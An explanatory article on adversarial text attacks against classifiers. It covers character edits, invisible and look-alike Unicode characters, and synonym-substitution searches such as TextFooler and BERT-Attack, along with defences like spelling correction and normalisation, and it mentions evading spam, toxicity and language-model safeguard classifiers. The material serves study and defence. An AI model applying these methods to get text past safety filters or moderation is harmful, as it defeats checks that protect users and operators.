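# Adversarial text attacks on classifiers, and why detecting and rejecting them can fail

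## Text classifiers, adversarial text and the ways to respond

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. An adversarial text is one that somebody has altered so that a classifier mislabels it but people still understand it the same way. The alteration, called a perturbation, can be as small as a single letter. A common defence is to run a detector, a procedure that decides whether an attacker has altered an input, and reject any input it flags.

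### From a review to a label

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested BERT, a Google language model, after it had been further trained on film reviews. BERT correctly labelled the one-line review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." as negative. When they changed "film" to "films", BERT labelled it positive.

One letter can do that because of how the program processes a sentence. It first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Older systems use whole words as tokens; BERT and its successors also use pieces of words, so a rare or misspelled word is split into fragments. The program then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, called its embedding. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a public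 table called GloVe that holds 300 numbers for every word. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar lists, so the embeddings of "film" and "films" are close, but the two words are still separate entries. The network then works only with the numbers and makes no further use of the four letters the words share, which are all a human reader notices.

The network's layers combine the embeddings and output one score, called a logit, for each label. The label with the highest logit is the prediction. In a task with two labels, the gap between the logits measures how far a text is from being mislabelled. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents an attack that works only by reducing this gap until it changes sign.

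Most classifiers also convert the logits into confidences, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The usual formula, softmax, raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum:

confidence in label *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ))

where *z*ᵢ is the logit of label *i* and *k* is the number of labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the review gets a logit of 1.2 for "negative" and 0.4 for "positive". The confidences are then 0.69 and 0.31. If the extra "s" moves the logits to 0.7 and 0.9, the confidences become 0.45 and 0.55, and the label flips. Neither logit moved very far.

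A classifier can assign the wrong label with high confidence. Dong and colleagues describe a favourable review that an attack had reworded. Two networks classified it as negative, one with 97% confidence and the other with 68%.

Large language models can also classify text without training on labelled examples. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) attacks a set-up in which the operator sends the model an instruction together with the text, the model answers in ordinary words, and a program maps the answer to a label. The model is much larger than a classifier trained for the task, but the system still takes in a text and returns one of a few labels.

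### What makes a text adversarial

Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for the original text and *y* for its true label, the one a competent reader would give. An altered text *x*′ is adversarial if four conditions hold:

1. *f*(*x*) = *y*. The classifier labels the original correctly.
2. The true label of *x*′ is still *y*.
3. *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*. The classifier mislabels the altered text.
4. *C*₁(*x*, *x*′), …, *C*ₙ(*x*, *x*′) are all true, where each *C* is a stated limit on the edit.

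The scheme of a correctly labelled input, a goal and a list of limits comes from Morris and colleagues. Some attackers narrow the goal in condition 3 to one particular wrong label, which makes a difference only when there are more than two labels. On the second condition, the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) requires an edit to leave the "should-be" output unchanged, since otherwise the classifier has made no error. This condition needs stating separately because keeping the meaning usually, but not always, satisfies it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct answer.

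They sort their limits on the edit into four types and illustrate them with bad edits of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Limit | What it requires | An edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The text still means the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammar | The edit adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Few characters or words change | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
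| Non-suspicion | A reader would not suspect an edit | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

Which of these matter depends on the attacker. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs good grammar, but someone uploading an illegal PDF doesn't have to avoid suspicion, because the people who download it know it has been tampered with and don't mind.

These limits are easy to overlook. TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for supposed synonyms, changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a review to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative. A human reader probably would too, in which case conditions 2 and 4 both fail and the text is not adversarial, even if the attack is scored as a success.

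In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) keep the core of the definition, requiring the model to label the text correctly before the edit and differently after it. They maximise similarity and fluency instead of using pass-or-fail tests as Morris and colleagues do, and they also limit how often the attacker may query the model. They test their attack on models from BERT up to GPT-4o.

Three kinds of text resemble adversarial text without being adversarial. One is text with typos. A typo can produce exactly the string an attacker would have chosen, and the characters don't show whether the change was intentional. Attackers also exploit this resemblance. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni et al., 2022) describes an attack that replaces words with spelling mistakes collected from real writers.

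An unusual but honest text, such as a review written in dialect or in deliberately old-fashioned English, is not an altered version of another text, so there is an *x* but no *x*′.

Classifiers also commonly make plain mistakes, where they mislabel an unaltered text and condition 1 fails. The six classifiers that Dong and colleagues trained on news stories and film reviews mislabelled between 11% and 22% of unaltered test texts. The US standards institute NIST (2025) treats this kind of inaccuracy as outside the subject of adversarial attacks.

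### What the attacker can see

How an attacker finds an edit that works depends largely on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's parameters, which are the numbers set by training, and can use them to compute gradients. Gradients show how much a score would rise or fall if each number in an embedding changed slightly, which helps the attacker choose which words to change. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit texts and read the output. NIST also recognises gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the network's design but not its parameters.

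Some black-box services return confidences or logits, so the attacker can see how each trial edit changes the score well before the label changes. Others return only the label. Guo and colleagues consider label-only access more realistic, since most commercial services do not reveal confidences, and harder for the attacker, because most trial edits change nothing the attacker can observe. Every query may also cost money, and a long run of nearly identical texts could expose the attacker.

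### Spam filters and after

The subject began with spam. *Adversarial Classification*, by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), recounts that simple statistical filters worked well until spammers learned to insert innocent words into their emails and break up the incriminating ones with punctuation. The paper models the contest as a game in which the spammer loses points for each change and gains them when a message gets through, so the spammer will not edit an email so heavily that it no longer sells the product. This is a commercial version of Condition 2. The model assumes that the spammer knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to beat it. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested the insertion of innocent words on two real filters. They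 took a short spam message that both filters caught and made 1,000 variants, each with 100 common English words added. SpamBayes passed 943 of them as legitimate and was unsure about the other 57, while CRM114 caught them all. With 100 random dictionary words instead, SpamBayes passed none as legitimate but was unsure about 978.

Spam filtering and the moderation of posts on online platforms are still standard uses of text classifiers in 2026. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years. This figure gives an idea of the scale of moderation, but it isn't a count of classifier errors, because people make such decisions too.

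Newer safeguard classifiers screen the requests people send to a language model, or the model's answers, for unsafe content. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its models Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and passes many of the requests they block to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes safety classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a restricted task or when the main model produces something harmful. In all these settings, someone can benefit from a wrong label, such as a spammer, a user whose posts keep getting removed or a person seeking forbidden instructions.

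### Reject, repair or withstand

Suppose the altered review, the one with "films", arrives at a service that tallies opinions about a film. The operator can respond in one of three ways.

Rejection means refusing to process a text because a detector has flagged it as altered. A rejected review, for example, is left out of the tally, or its writer gets an error message. This differs from spam filtering, because a spam filter blocks a message based on its label, while an operator rejects a text because they no longer trust its label.

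Repair means rewriting the suspicious text so that the classifier labels it correctly, for instance by putting "film" back or by paraphrasing the sentence. The review stays in the tally as a negative one. Repair usually also relies on a detector to pick out the texts that need it.

The remaining option is a classifier that labels both versions "negative", so the edit doesn't need to be detected. Most of the defences that Goyal and colleagues survey take this approach. The majority of these use adversarial training, which adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training data. A smaller group aims for certified robustness, a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the classifier's label for a particular text.

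### The argument against rejection

Dong and colleagues make the case against rejection in the introduction to their paper on repair. They start from the claim that no method of training gets rid of adversarial texts completely, which leaves an operator who has detected one with the question of what to do next. Their answer can be set out as follows:

1. Detectors raise false alarms. They flag a share of normal texts that is too large to neglect, and this applies especially to the simple detectors available for text. A service that rejects what its detector flags therefore turns away honest users.
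2. Some services cannot refuse an input. The examples are edits on Wikipedia, Twitter and GitHub, where Dong and colleagues think it a bad idea to reject a contribution even on suspicion that it is malicious, and much better to suggest a small correction.
3. Rejecting everything suspicious invites denial of service, an attack that stops legitimate users from being served. An attacker can bring it about by feeding the system adversarial inputs.
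4. Therefore, something other than rejection is needed.

The three premises are independent. A better detector would weaken the first. The second would hold even if detectors never made a mistake, because it concerns what a service owes its contributors. The third concerns what an attacker can do with the rejection rule itself. The conclusion does not specify what should replace rejection. Dong and colleagues choose repair over a more robust classifier because they start from the claim that training alone will always let some adversarial texts through.

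## How character changes fool a classifier

Single-character edits are the simplest evidence for the claim that some adversarial texts always get through. An attacker can make them without knowing grammar or synonyms, and readers usually skim over them. They are also the easiest edits to undo, and an operator who can restore the original letters has no reason to reject the text.

### What one wrong letter does to the input

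Suppose a reviewer tries to type "nature" but hits the key next to "r" and types "natuee". If the classifier's vocabulary consists of whole words, it replaces this string with a single entry used for all unknown words. Almost any misspelling is replaced in the same way, because few possible strings are in the vocabulary. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, point out that seven letters can form about 8 billion strings, while a vocabulary often holds no more than 50,000 words. A misspelled "terrible" and a misspelled "wonderful" therefore reach the network as the same vector.

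BERT's tokenizer takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of a word, then does the same with the rest. In the lower-case English version, "nature" is a single entry, but "natuee" is split into nat, ##ue and ##e, where ## marks a piece that continues a word. The network therefore receives three vectors instead of one, and none of them is the vector for "nature". The classifier may still choose the right label based on the surrounding words, but it isn't guaranteed to.

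Other classifiers compute a word's vector from its letters, so no string is unknown to them, but character changes can still mislead them. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) found in *HotFlip* that a single edit often moved a word's vector close to those of unrelated words. When "local" became "loral", its nearest neighbours were "moral" and "coral".

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) compared these kinds of input on film reviews, each with one of two labels. Their attacker could swap, drop, add or mistype letters inside a word, but could not change the word's first or last letter or edit very short words or common function words. When allowed one edit, the attacker tried every possible edit until the classifier's label changed. When allowed two, it kept the most damaging first edit and searched again for a second.

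| What the classifier receives | Accuracy, no attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

Accuracy can fall below 50%, the rate of random guessing, because the attacker picks the edit after seeing how the classifier responds. BERT is the most accurate model before the attack, but a one-letter edit cuts its accuracy by about half. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the number of options each model gives the attacker. In a model that reads whole words, nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" has the same effect, so if one fails, nearly all do. When a model reads word pieces or characters instead, each misspelling is a different input and gives the attacker another chance. The edits hardly affected human readers.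 In a check of 50 successful attacks, 48 reviews kept their sentiment.

### Choosing the letter with a gradient

Trying every edit is slow on longer texts. HotFlip, the attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, uses white-box access to estimate the effect of all of them at once. It represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the character. Replacing the letter *a* with *b* means subtracting 1 at *a*'s position and adding 1 at *b*'s. The attacker wants to raise the loss *J*, which grows as the classifier's confidence in the true label falls. The estimated change is

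Δ*J* ≈ ∂*J*/∂*x*ᵢⱼ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂*J*/∂*x*ᵢⱼ⁽ᵃ⁾

where *x*ᵢⱼ is the *j*-th character of the *i*-th word, and the two terms are the gradient's entries for the new letter and the old one. The attacker picks the position and replacement with the largest difference.

This is a first-order estimate. It takes the slope of the loss at the current text and assumes that the slope stays the same up to the new letter, which is only roughly true. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols allows 200 × 69 = 13,800 replacements, and testing them all would take one run of the classifier for each. HotFlip is faster because it needs only one run forward and one backward. It treats an insertion or deletion as a chain of replacements, because the later letters of the word all shift by one place. For several edits, it keeps the ten most promising versions of the text and recomputes the gradient after each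 step.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-based network that sorted news stories into four topics. They changed at most 10% of the characters and, to avoid changing the meaning, accepted an edit only if the result was not a word in the vocabulary. The attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. With replacements alone, it succeeded 98.16% of the time on the full test set. In a story about the centenary of Soweto, a South African township, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the prediction from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. The median accuracy of human readers fell by less than two percentage points on the altered stories.

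### Choosing the word without one

A spammer rarely has the filter's parameters. Gao and colleagues designed their attack, DeepWordBug, for a black-box service that returns confidences. It first gives every word a score. The simplest score is the drop in confidence when the attacker replaces that word with the "unknown" entry:

score(*x*ᵢ) = *F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ, …, *x*ₙ) − *F*(*x*₁, …, unknown, …, *x*ₙ)

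where *F* is the model's confidence in its original label. Two other scores measure how much a word adds to the text before it or to the text after it, and a fourth combines these two. The attack then misspells the highest-scoring words by swapping two adjacent letters or by substituting, deleting or inserting one.

With up to 30 character edits per text, DeepWordBug reduced the accuracy of a word-based network by an average of 68% of its original value across eight datasets, and that of a character-based network by 48%. On the Enron collection of spam and ordinary email, the word-based network fell from 96.4% to 25.8%. Thirty edits is a high limit, though. The Enron emails average 190 words, but the news stories in the same study average only 41, so most of their words could be misspelled. Gao and colleagues report that five edits were enough to get many texts past the classifier.

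Their comparison also shows that the choice of word matters far more than the choice of misspelling. Misspelling random words reduced the word-based network's accuracy by only 7%. Choosing the words with the largest gradients reduced it by 16%, even though that method had white-box access. Gao and colleagues conclude that the gradient is a poor measure of a word's importance. This fits the weakness of first-order estimates, since replacing a whole word is a much larger change than a gradient can describe.

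In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) used a similar method to attack commercial services. Their black-box attack first classifies each sentence separately to find those that get the same label as the whole text. It then scores each word in those sentences by how much the classifier's confidence drops when the word is removed. For each important word, it tries five edits: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a letter with a look-alike or a keyboard neighbour, and replacing the whole word with one of similar meaning. It keeps the edit that lowers the confidence most. The number of edits is not fixed, but the attack fails if a measure of similarity to the original text falls to 0.8 or below.

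On long film reviews, TextBugger fooled Amazon's and Microsoft's sentiment services every time, changing 1.2% of the words for Amazon and 5.7% for Microsoft. It fooled Google's Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity, 60.1% of the time. Some of the changes were whole-word replacements, but the attack used those less often than most types of character edit. People labelled 94.9% of the altered texts correctly, compared with 95.5% of the originals. The services date from 2018, and the companies told Li and colleagues that they would fix the problem.

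### Characters a reader cannot see

A misspelling is at least visible. Computers store text as numbered characters under the Unicode standard, which covers most of the world's scripts, and two different strings of numbers can look identical on a screen. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, describe four ways to exploit this:

- Invisible characters take up no space. Between words they add unknown tokens, and inside a word they can break it into shorter ones.
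- Look-alikes, or homoglyphs, are letters from other scripts, such as the Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a". The word gets a rare vector or becomes unknown.
- Reordering characters, which exist so that Hebrew or Arabic can appear within English text, make the display order differ from the stored order. The classifier processes the stored order.
- Deletion characters, such as a backspace, remove a neighbouring letter from the display but leave it in the model's input.

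When Boucher and colleagues typed "paypal" with one Cyrillic letter into Google Translate, the Russian output was the word for "father". Their black-box attack makes up to five insertions or replacements per text. It searches for the best positions by trial and selection, starting from 32 random candidates and improving them for up to ten rounds. On 250 toxic sentences, the last three methods cut the performance of an IBM toxicity classifier by up to 75%. On a Facebook model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, the attacker got a chosen label up to 80.0% of the time, compared with about 33% at the start, because one of the three labels was already correct. When the model returned only the label, without confidences, the rate was still 79.6%.

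Invisible characters had no effect on the IBM classifier or on two of the other models. Boucher and colleagues think these models' tokenizers probably discard such characters, or that the training data already contained them. So one of the four attacks can fail because of a routine cleaning step that nobody designed as a defence.

Criminals used this trick before researchers measured it. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a phishing campaign from late 2018 in which attackers got malicious links past Microsoft Office 365's filters by putting zero-width characters inside them.

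### Correcting the spelling

The obvious defense against misspellings is to correct them before classification. Li and colleagues tested this by running TextBugger's output through a context-aware Microsoft spelling checker.

| Service and task | Attack success | After spelling correction |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, film reviews | 100.0% | 20.8% |
| Microsoft, film reviews | 100.0% | 32.2% |
| IBM Watson, film reviews | 97.1% | 27.1% |
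| Google Cloud, film reviews | 70.1% | 22.2% |
| Google Perspective, toxic comments | 60.1% | 35.6% |
| ParallelDots, toxic comments | 82.1% | 40.3% |

An off-the-shelf checker removed most of the attack's effect on reviews but rather less of it on toxic comments. Part of the remaining effect came from whole-word replacements, of which the checker corrected fewer than 10%. The attack was not designed to evade the checker, so these figures overstate how well the checker would work against one that was.

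Pruthi and colleagues built a corrector, a network that predicts the intended word from a misspelled one and its context. For each word, it receives the first letter, the last letter and a count of each letter in between, so swapping two inner letters doesn't change its input. They trained it on film reviews with random misspellings. If it can't identify a word, it can pass the word on unchanged, replace it with a neutral word such as "a", or use a second corrector with a larger vocabulary.

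Using the neutral word as the fallback raised BERT's accuracy under a one-letter attack from 45.8% to 75.0%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 90.3% to 88.3%. An open-source spelling checker, After the Deadline, raised accuracy under the attack to 67.0%, and retraining BERT on adversarial texts raised it to only 47.0%.

The most accurate corrector was not the best defence. The version with the second corrector got 6.9% of words wrong, against 10.6% for the version with the neutral word, yet BERT's accuracy was lower with it, at 73.0%. Pruthi and colleagues trace this to a quantity they call sensitivity, the share of an attacker's possible misspellings that reach the classifier as distinct inputs:

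sensitivity = average over texts of (number of distinct inputs after correction ÷ number of misspellings tried)

For word-piece and character models, the figure is about 30% if unrecognised words pass through unchanged, 15% if the second corrector handles them and 11% if the neutral word replaces them. A corrector that always makes the same mistake gives the attacker fewer options than one whose mistakes are less frequent but more varied.

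Spelling correction can also make a classifier less accurate. Under a one-letter attack, the spelling corrector After the Deadline reduced the accuracy of the classifier that takes whole words from 58.6% to 55.8%. This is probably because a bad correction gives the classifier a real but wrong word, whereas an uncorrected misspelling is treated as "unknown", which is at least neutral.

Names are a particular problem for the neutral-word version, which overwrites them even when they are spelled correctly. This reduced BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0% to 84.0% on a task where it judged whether two sentences had the same meaning. Slang is also difficult to correct because some misspellings are deliberate and carry meaning. The review of earlier work in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) gives the example of "sooorry", where the extra letters add emotion that a corrector would remove.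 A corrector that knows only English would do even worse on a review written in Spanish, because it could only return wrong English words or a string of "a"s.

Spelling checkers miss edits that turn one correctly spelled word into another. In the one-line review, changing "film" to "films" fooled BERT and left the sentence grammatical.

### Normalising the characters

Invisible edits are easier to remove, because the operator doesn't have to guess what the writer meant. Boucher and colleagues recommend stripping invisible characters, applying deletion characters and putting reordered text into its display order before classification. This repairs the text without rejecting it. Rejecting every text that contains invisible characters would be a mistake, because Persian spelling uses a zero-width character and many emoji contain another.

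Look-alike characters are harder to handle. Unicode's standard normalisation merges different encodings of the same character, such as an "é" stored as one unit or as a letter plus an accent. It doesn't change a Cyrillic "a" to a Latin one, because they are different letters and the Cyrillic one is correct in a Russian word. The operator therefore needs a separate table of look-alikes and a way to tell when a letter belongs to the language of the text. Boucher and colleagues call building a complete table daunting, given the size of Unicode.

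They also tested a defence against all four methods. They turned the text into an image and ran optical character recognition on it, so that the model got only what a person would see. On a translation model, this stopped every attack with invisible, reordering or deletion characters and most of those with look-alikes. It also lowered the standard translation score on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the recognition makes mistakes. *When Vision Fails* (2023) reports that attackers can also significantly degrade models that work from rendered text by adding accents and similar marks to letters, while people can still understand the text.

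### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Small classifiers are still vulnerable to character changes. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, sent altered spam to phones running three filtering apps. They first found that invisible and look-alike characters arrived intact on both Android and iPhone, but characters that reorder text did not. The table gives the share of spam messages that each app caught.

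| App | Unaltered | Space inserted | Letter inserted | Invisible characters | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 47.3% | 62.7% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 51.4% | 66.7% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 54.8% | 68.4% | 46.3% | 40.4% |

A BERT classifier that Salman and colleagues trained themselves did much better against visible edits. It detected 99.0% of unaltered spam, 94.1% with inserted spaces and 96.9% with inserted letters, but only 41.3% with look-alike characters. BERT may still have the weakness Pruthi and colleagues found, because the visible edits in the SMS study could change only one character in each of 500 common spam words and left links and phone numbers intact. Plenty of evidence of spam therefore remained.

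Look-alike characters also fool classifiers that label text as machine-written or human. *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (2020) replaced every "e" and "a" with look-alikes, after which a classifier based on the model RoBERTa recognised only 0.26% of machine-written texts. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) repeated the method on a RoBERTa classifier that had caught all the unaltered samples. Replacing 5% of characters let 13% of texts escape detection, and replacing 20% let 41% escape. Further replacements had no additional effect. The attack was much weaker than in 2020, though the two tests did not replace the same letters. The newer classifier handled paraphrasing well, so it is more vulnerable to changes in how text is encoded than to changes in wording.

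Large language models handle character changes far better. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) found that they keep a fair degree of comprehension even with invisible characters between all the visible ones, which breaks up every normal token. The studies reviewed in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* found GPT-4 the most robust of the models they tested and close to human readers in its tolerance of misspellings. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and today's models are considerably stronger. However, *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that even a typo such as "libarary" for "library" significantly lowers the performance of both small and large models, though the effect is smaller for larger ones. These results concern comprehension, translation and question answering, so they are only indirect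 evidence of how often an attacker could flip a label. They do suggest that typos are much less of a threat to an operator who can afford a large model as a classifier than to one running a small filter on a phone.

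## How word substitutions fool a classifier

If an attacker replaces whole words with other correctly spelled words, a spelling checker finds nothing to correct. But while readers can mentally correct a misspelling, they take a substituted word at face value. The substitution therefore has to change the classifier's label without changing the label a reader would give the text, and studies disagree about how often that happens.

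### The two-step search

Suppose a text has 20 words and each has 10 possible synonyms. There are 20 × 10 = 200 ways to change one word. There are 190 pairs of words, each with 10 × 10 combinations, so there are 19,000 ways to change two. Including the original, this gives 19,201 texts with at most two changes. Allowing a third change would add 1.14 million more, and with no limit the total is 11²⁰, or roughly 7 × 10²⁰. A black-box attacker would need one query to test each text.

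Most attacks avoid this by first ranking the words by importance and then replacing them in that order until the label flips. The ranking rests on the same idea as DeepWordBug's, that a word matters if the classifier's confidence falls when the word disappears. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, use this formula in their attack, TextFooler:

importance(*w*ᵢ) = *F*(*X*, *y*) − *F*(*X* without *w*ᵢ, *y*)

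where *X* is the text, *w*ᵢ is its *i*-th word and *F*(*X*, *y*) is the classifier's confidence in the original label *y*. If deleting the word is enough to flip the label to some other label *z*, the word is especially valuable to the attacker, and the formula adds the confidence that *z* gained:

importance(*w*ᵢ) = [*F*(*X*, *y*) − *F*(*X* without *w*ᵢ, *y*)] + [*F*(*X* without *w*ᵢ, *z*) − *F*(*X*, *z*)]

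Suppose a classifier labels the review "A charming film with a thin plot" as positive with a confidence of 0.80. The attacker skips function words such as "a" and "with" and deletes each of the other words in turn.

| Word deleted | Confidence in "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.35 | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 |
| plot | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| film | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| thin | 0.91 | −0.11 |

The attacker starts with "charming" and tries three synonyms. "Delightful" gives a confidence of 0.82, "pleasant" 0.66 and "quaint" 0.57. None of them flips the label, so the attacker keeps "quaint", which lowered the confidence most, and moves on to "plot". "Story" gives 0.53 and "storyline" gives 0.46, which is below 0.5, so the classifier now labels "A quaint film with a thin storyline" as negative. The attack took ten queries: one for the original, four for the deletions and five for the synonyms.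 For the 20-word text above, the same procedure needs at most 1 + 20 + 200 = 221 queries instead of 19,201.

This kind of search is called greedy because it never revises a choice. It could miss substitutions that work only in combination, but in practice it misses little. Morris and colleagues compared it with a genetic search, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines and mutates the best of them. With the same limits on the edits, the genetic search succeeded about four percentage points more often on one-line film reviews, but it needed an average of 3,226 queries per text, compared with 77 for the greedy search.

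TextFooler depends heavily on its ranking of words. Jin and colleagues tested it with and without the ranking, changing the same share of words each time. BERT's accuracy on one-line film reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5% when the attack changed the highest-ranked words, but only to 68.3% when it changed words chosen at random.

### Where the replacement words come from

The main attacks differ mostly in how they find candidates for the second step.

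Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, take synonyms from WordNet, a large database of English words. They also replace names with other names of the same type, such as a place with a place, and choose the one that occurs most often in texts with other labels. Their attack, PWWS, has an unusual ranking as well. For each word it first finds the replacement that lowers the confidence most and records the drop, Δ*P*ᵢ. It then measures the word's saliency, *S*ᵢ, which is the drop when an "unknown" entry takes the word's place. The score combines the two:

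score(*w*ᵢ) = Δ*P*ᵢ × exp(*S*ᵢ) / (exp(*S*₁) + … + exp(*S*ₙ))

A word can matter a lot to the classifier and still have no useful synonym, and this score ranks such a word lower. Saliency affects the score less than the attack's name suggests. Because confidences lie between 0 and 1, no word's saliency weight can be more than *e*, or about 2.7, times another's, so Δ*P*ᵢ mostly determines the ranking. Against a network that classified long film reviews, ranking by saliency alone changed 14.4% of the words and reduced accuracy to 9.6%, while PWWS changed only 3.8% of the words and reduced accuracy to 5.5%. However, PWWS has to try every synonym of every word before it makes its first replacement, which always takes about 220 queries for the 20-word text.

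TextFooler finds candidates among a word's neighbours in an embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each word. Ordinary embeddings place "good" close to "bad" because the two appear in similar contexts, so Jin and colleagues used a table already adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. TextFooler measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It takes up to 50 neighbours with a similarity above 0.7 and discards those that are a different part of speech. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, uses a separate model to turn the old and new sentences into embeddings, and drops the candidate if the two are not similar enough. If several candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original.

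These checks remove some bad candidates. In a review that called animated faces "expressive", the attack replaced that word with "affective" when it used the sentence check and with "diction" when it didn't. But the table has only one entry per word, whatever the word means in context. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the attack replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man who shows the ransom money to another.

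A language model can suggest replacements that fit the context. BERT was trained to predict hidden words in a large body of text, so it can also propose words for a gap in a sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides an important word and has BERT suggest 50 others. It can also insert a new word next to an important one. The suggestions usually fit the sentence, but they can change its meaning. If the attack hides "good" in "the food was good", BERT may well propose "bad". BAE relies on a part-of-speech check and a sentence similarity check to catch such cases.

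*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reduces this problem by leaving the word visible. BERT reads the whole original sentence, and the attack takes the words it rates most likely at that position. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could just as easily guess "dog", but seeing "cat" steers it towards related words. Because no word is hidden, the attacker also needs to run BERT only once per text. BERT still doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack filters out antonyms with a dictionary. Li, Ma and colleagues concede that antonyms and unrelated words sometimes get through.

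### How far accuracy falls

Li, Ma and colleagues compared their attack with TextFooler on BERT classifiers trained for four tasks.

| Texts (average length) | Accuracy before | Attack | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews (157 words) | 95.6% | TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| Yelp reviews (157 words) | 95.6% | BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| Film reviews (215 words) | 90.9% | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
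| Film reviews (215 words) | 90.9% | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| News by topic (43 words) | 94.2% | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| News by topic (43 words) | 94.2% | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| Real or fake news (885 words) | 97.8% | TextFooler | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Real or fake news (885 words) | 97.8% | BERT-Attack | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 |

An attacker can fool a classifier on reviews by changing only a few words, probably because a handful of opinion words decide the label. In a news story, more of the words indicate the topic. The PWWS attack was much less effective on news than on reviews, cutting one network's accuracy on news from 90.6% to 56.7% while changing 16.8% of the words.

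In Garg and Ramakrishnan's tests, BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 95.0% to 31.0% when the BAE attack only replaced words, and to 12.0% when it could both replace a word and insert another beside it. The TextFooler attack reduced accuracy to 27.0%.

Such comparisons are weak evidence of which search is better, because the attacks also differ in which edits they allow. TextFooler's developers reported a higher success rate than that of an earlier genetic attack. When Morris and colleagues applied the same limits to both, the genetic search did better, so TextFooler's lead had come from looser limits.

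The fall in the fake news classifier's accuracy from 97.8% to 19.3% under attack overstates the danger. It includes both real articles that the classifier now labels fake and fake articles that it now labels real. Jin and colleagues found the first error easy to cause and the second much harder, but someone spreading false stories wants only the second.

Altered texts that fool one classifier often don't fool another. Jin and colleagues took altered film reviews that had fooled one model and gave them to two others, which labelled between 75% and 90% of them correctly. An attacker therefore usually has to query the target itself.

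### When the attacker sees only the label

The importance formula needs confidences, so an attacker who sees only the label has to rank words in some other way.

*TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) gets around the lack of scores by classifying parts of the text. Given a positive review of several sentences, the attack submits each sentence alone and groups the sentences by label. The negative sentences together should be labelled negative. The attack then adds positive sentences to them, one at a time at first, to find which ones turn the mixture positive. A sentence that does so alone ranks as most important, one that needs a second sentence ranks lower, and one that needs more ranks lower still. Within the sentences, the attack ranks words by part of speech instead of by score, with adjectives ahead of adverbs.

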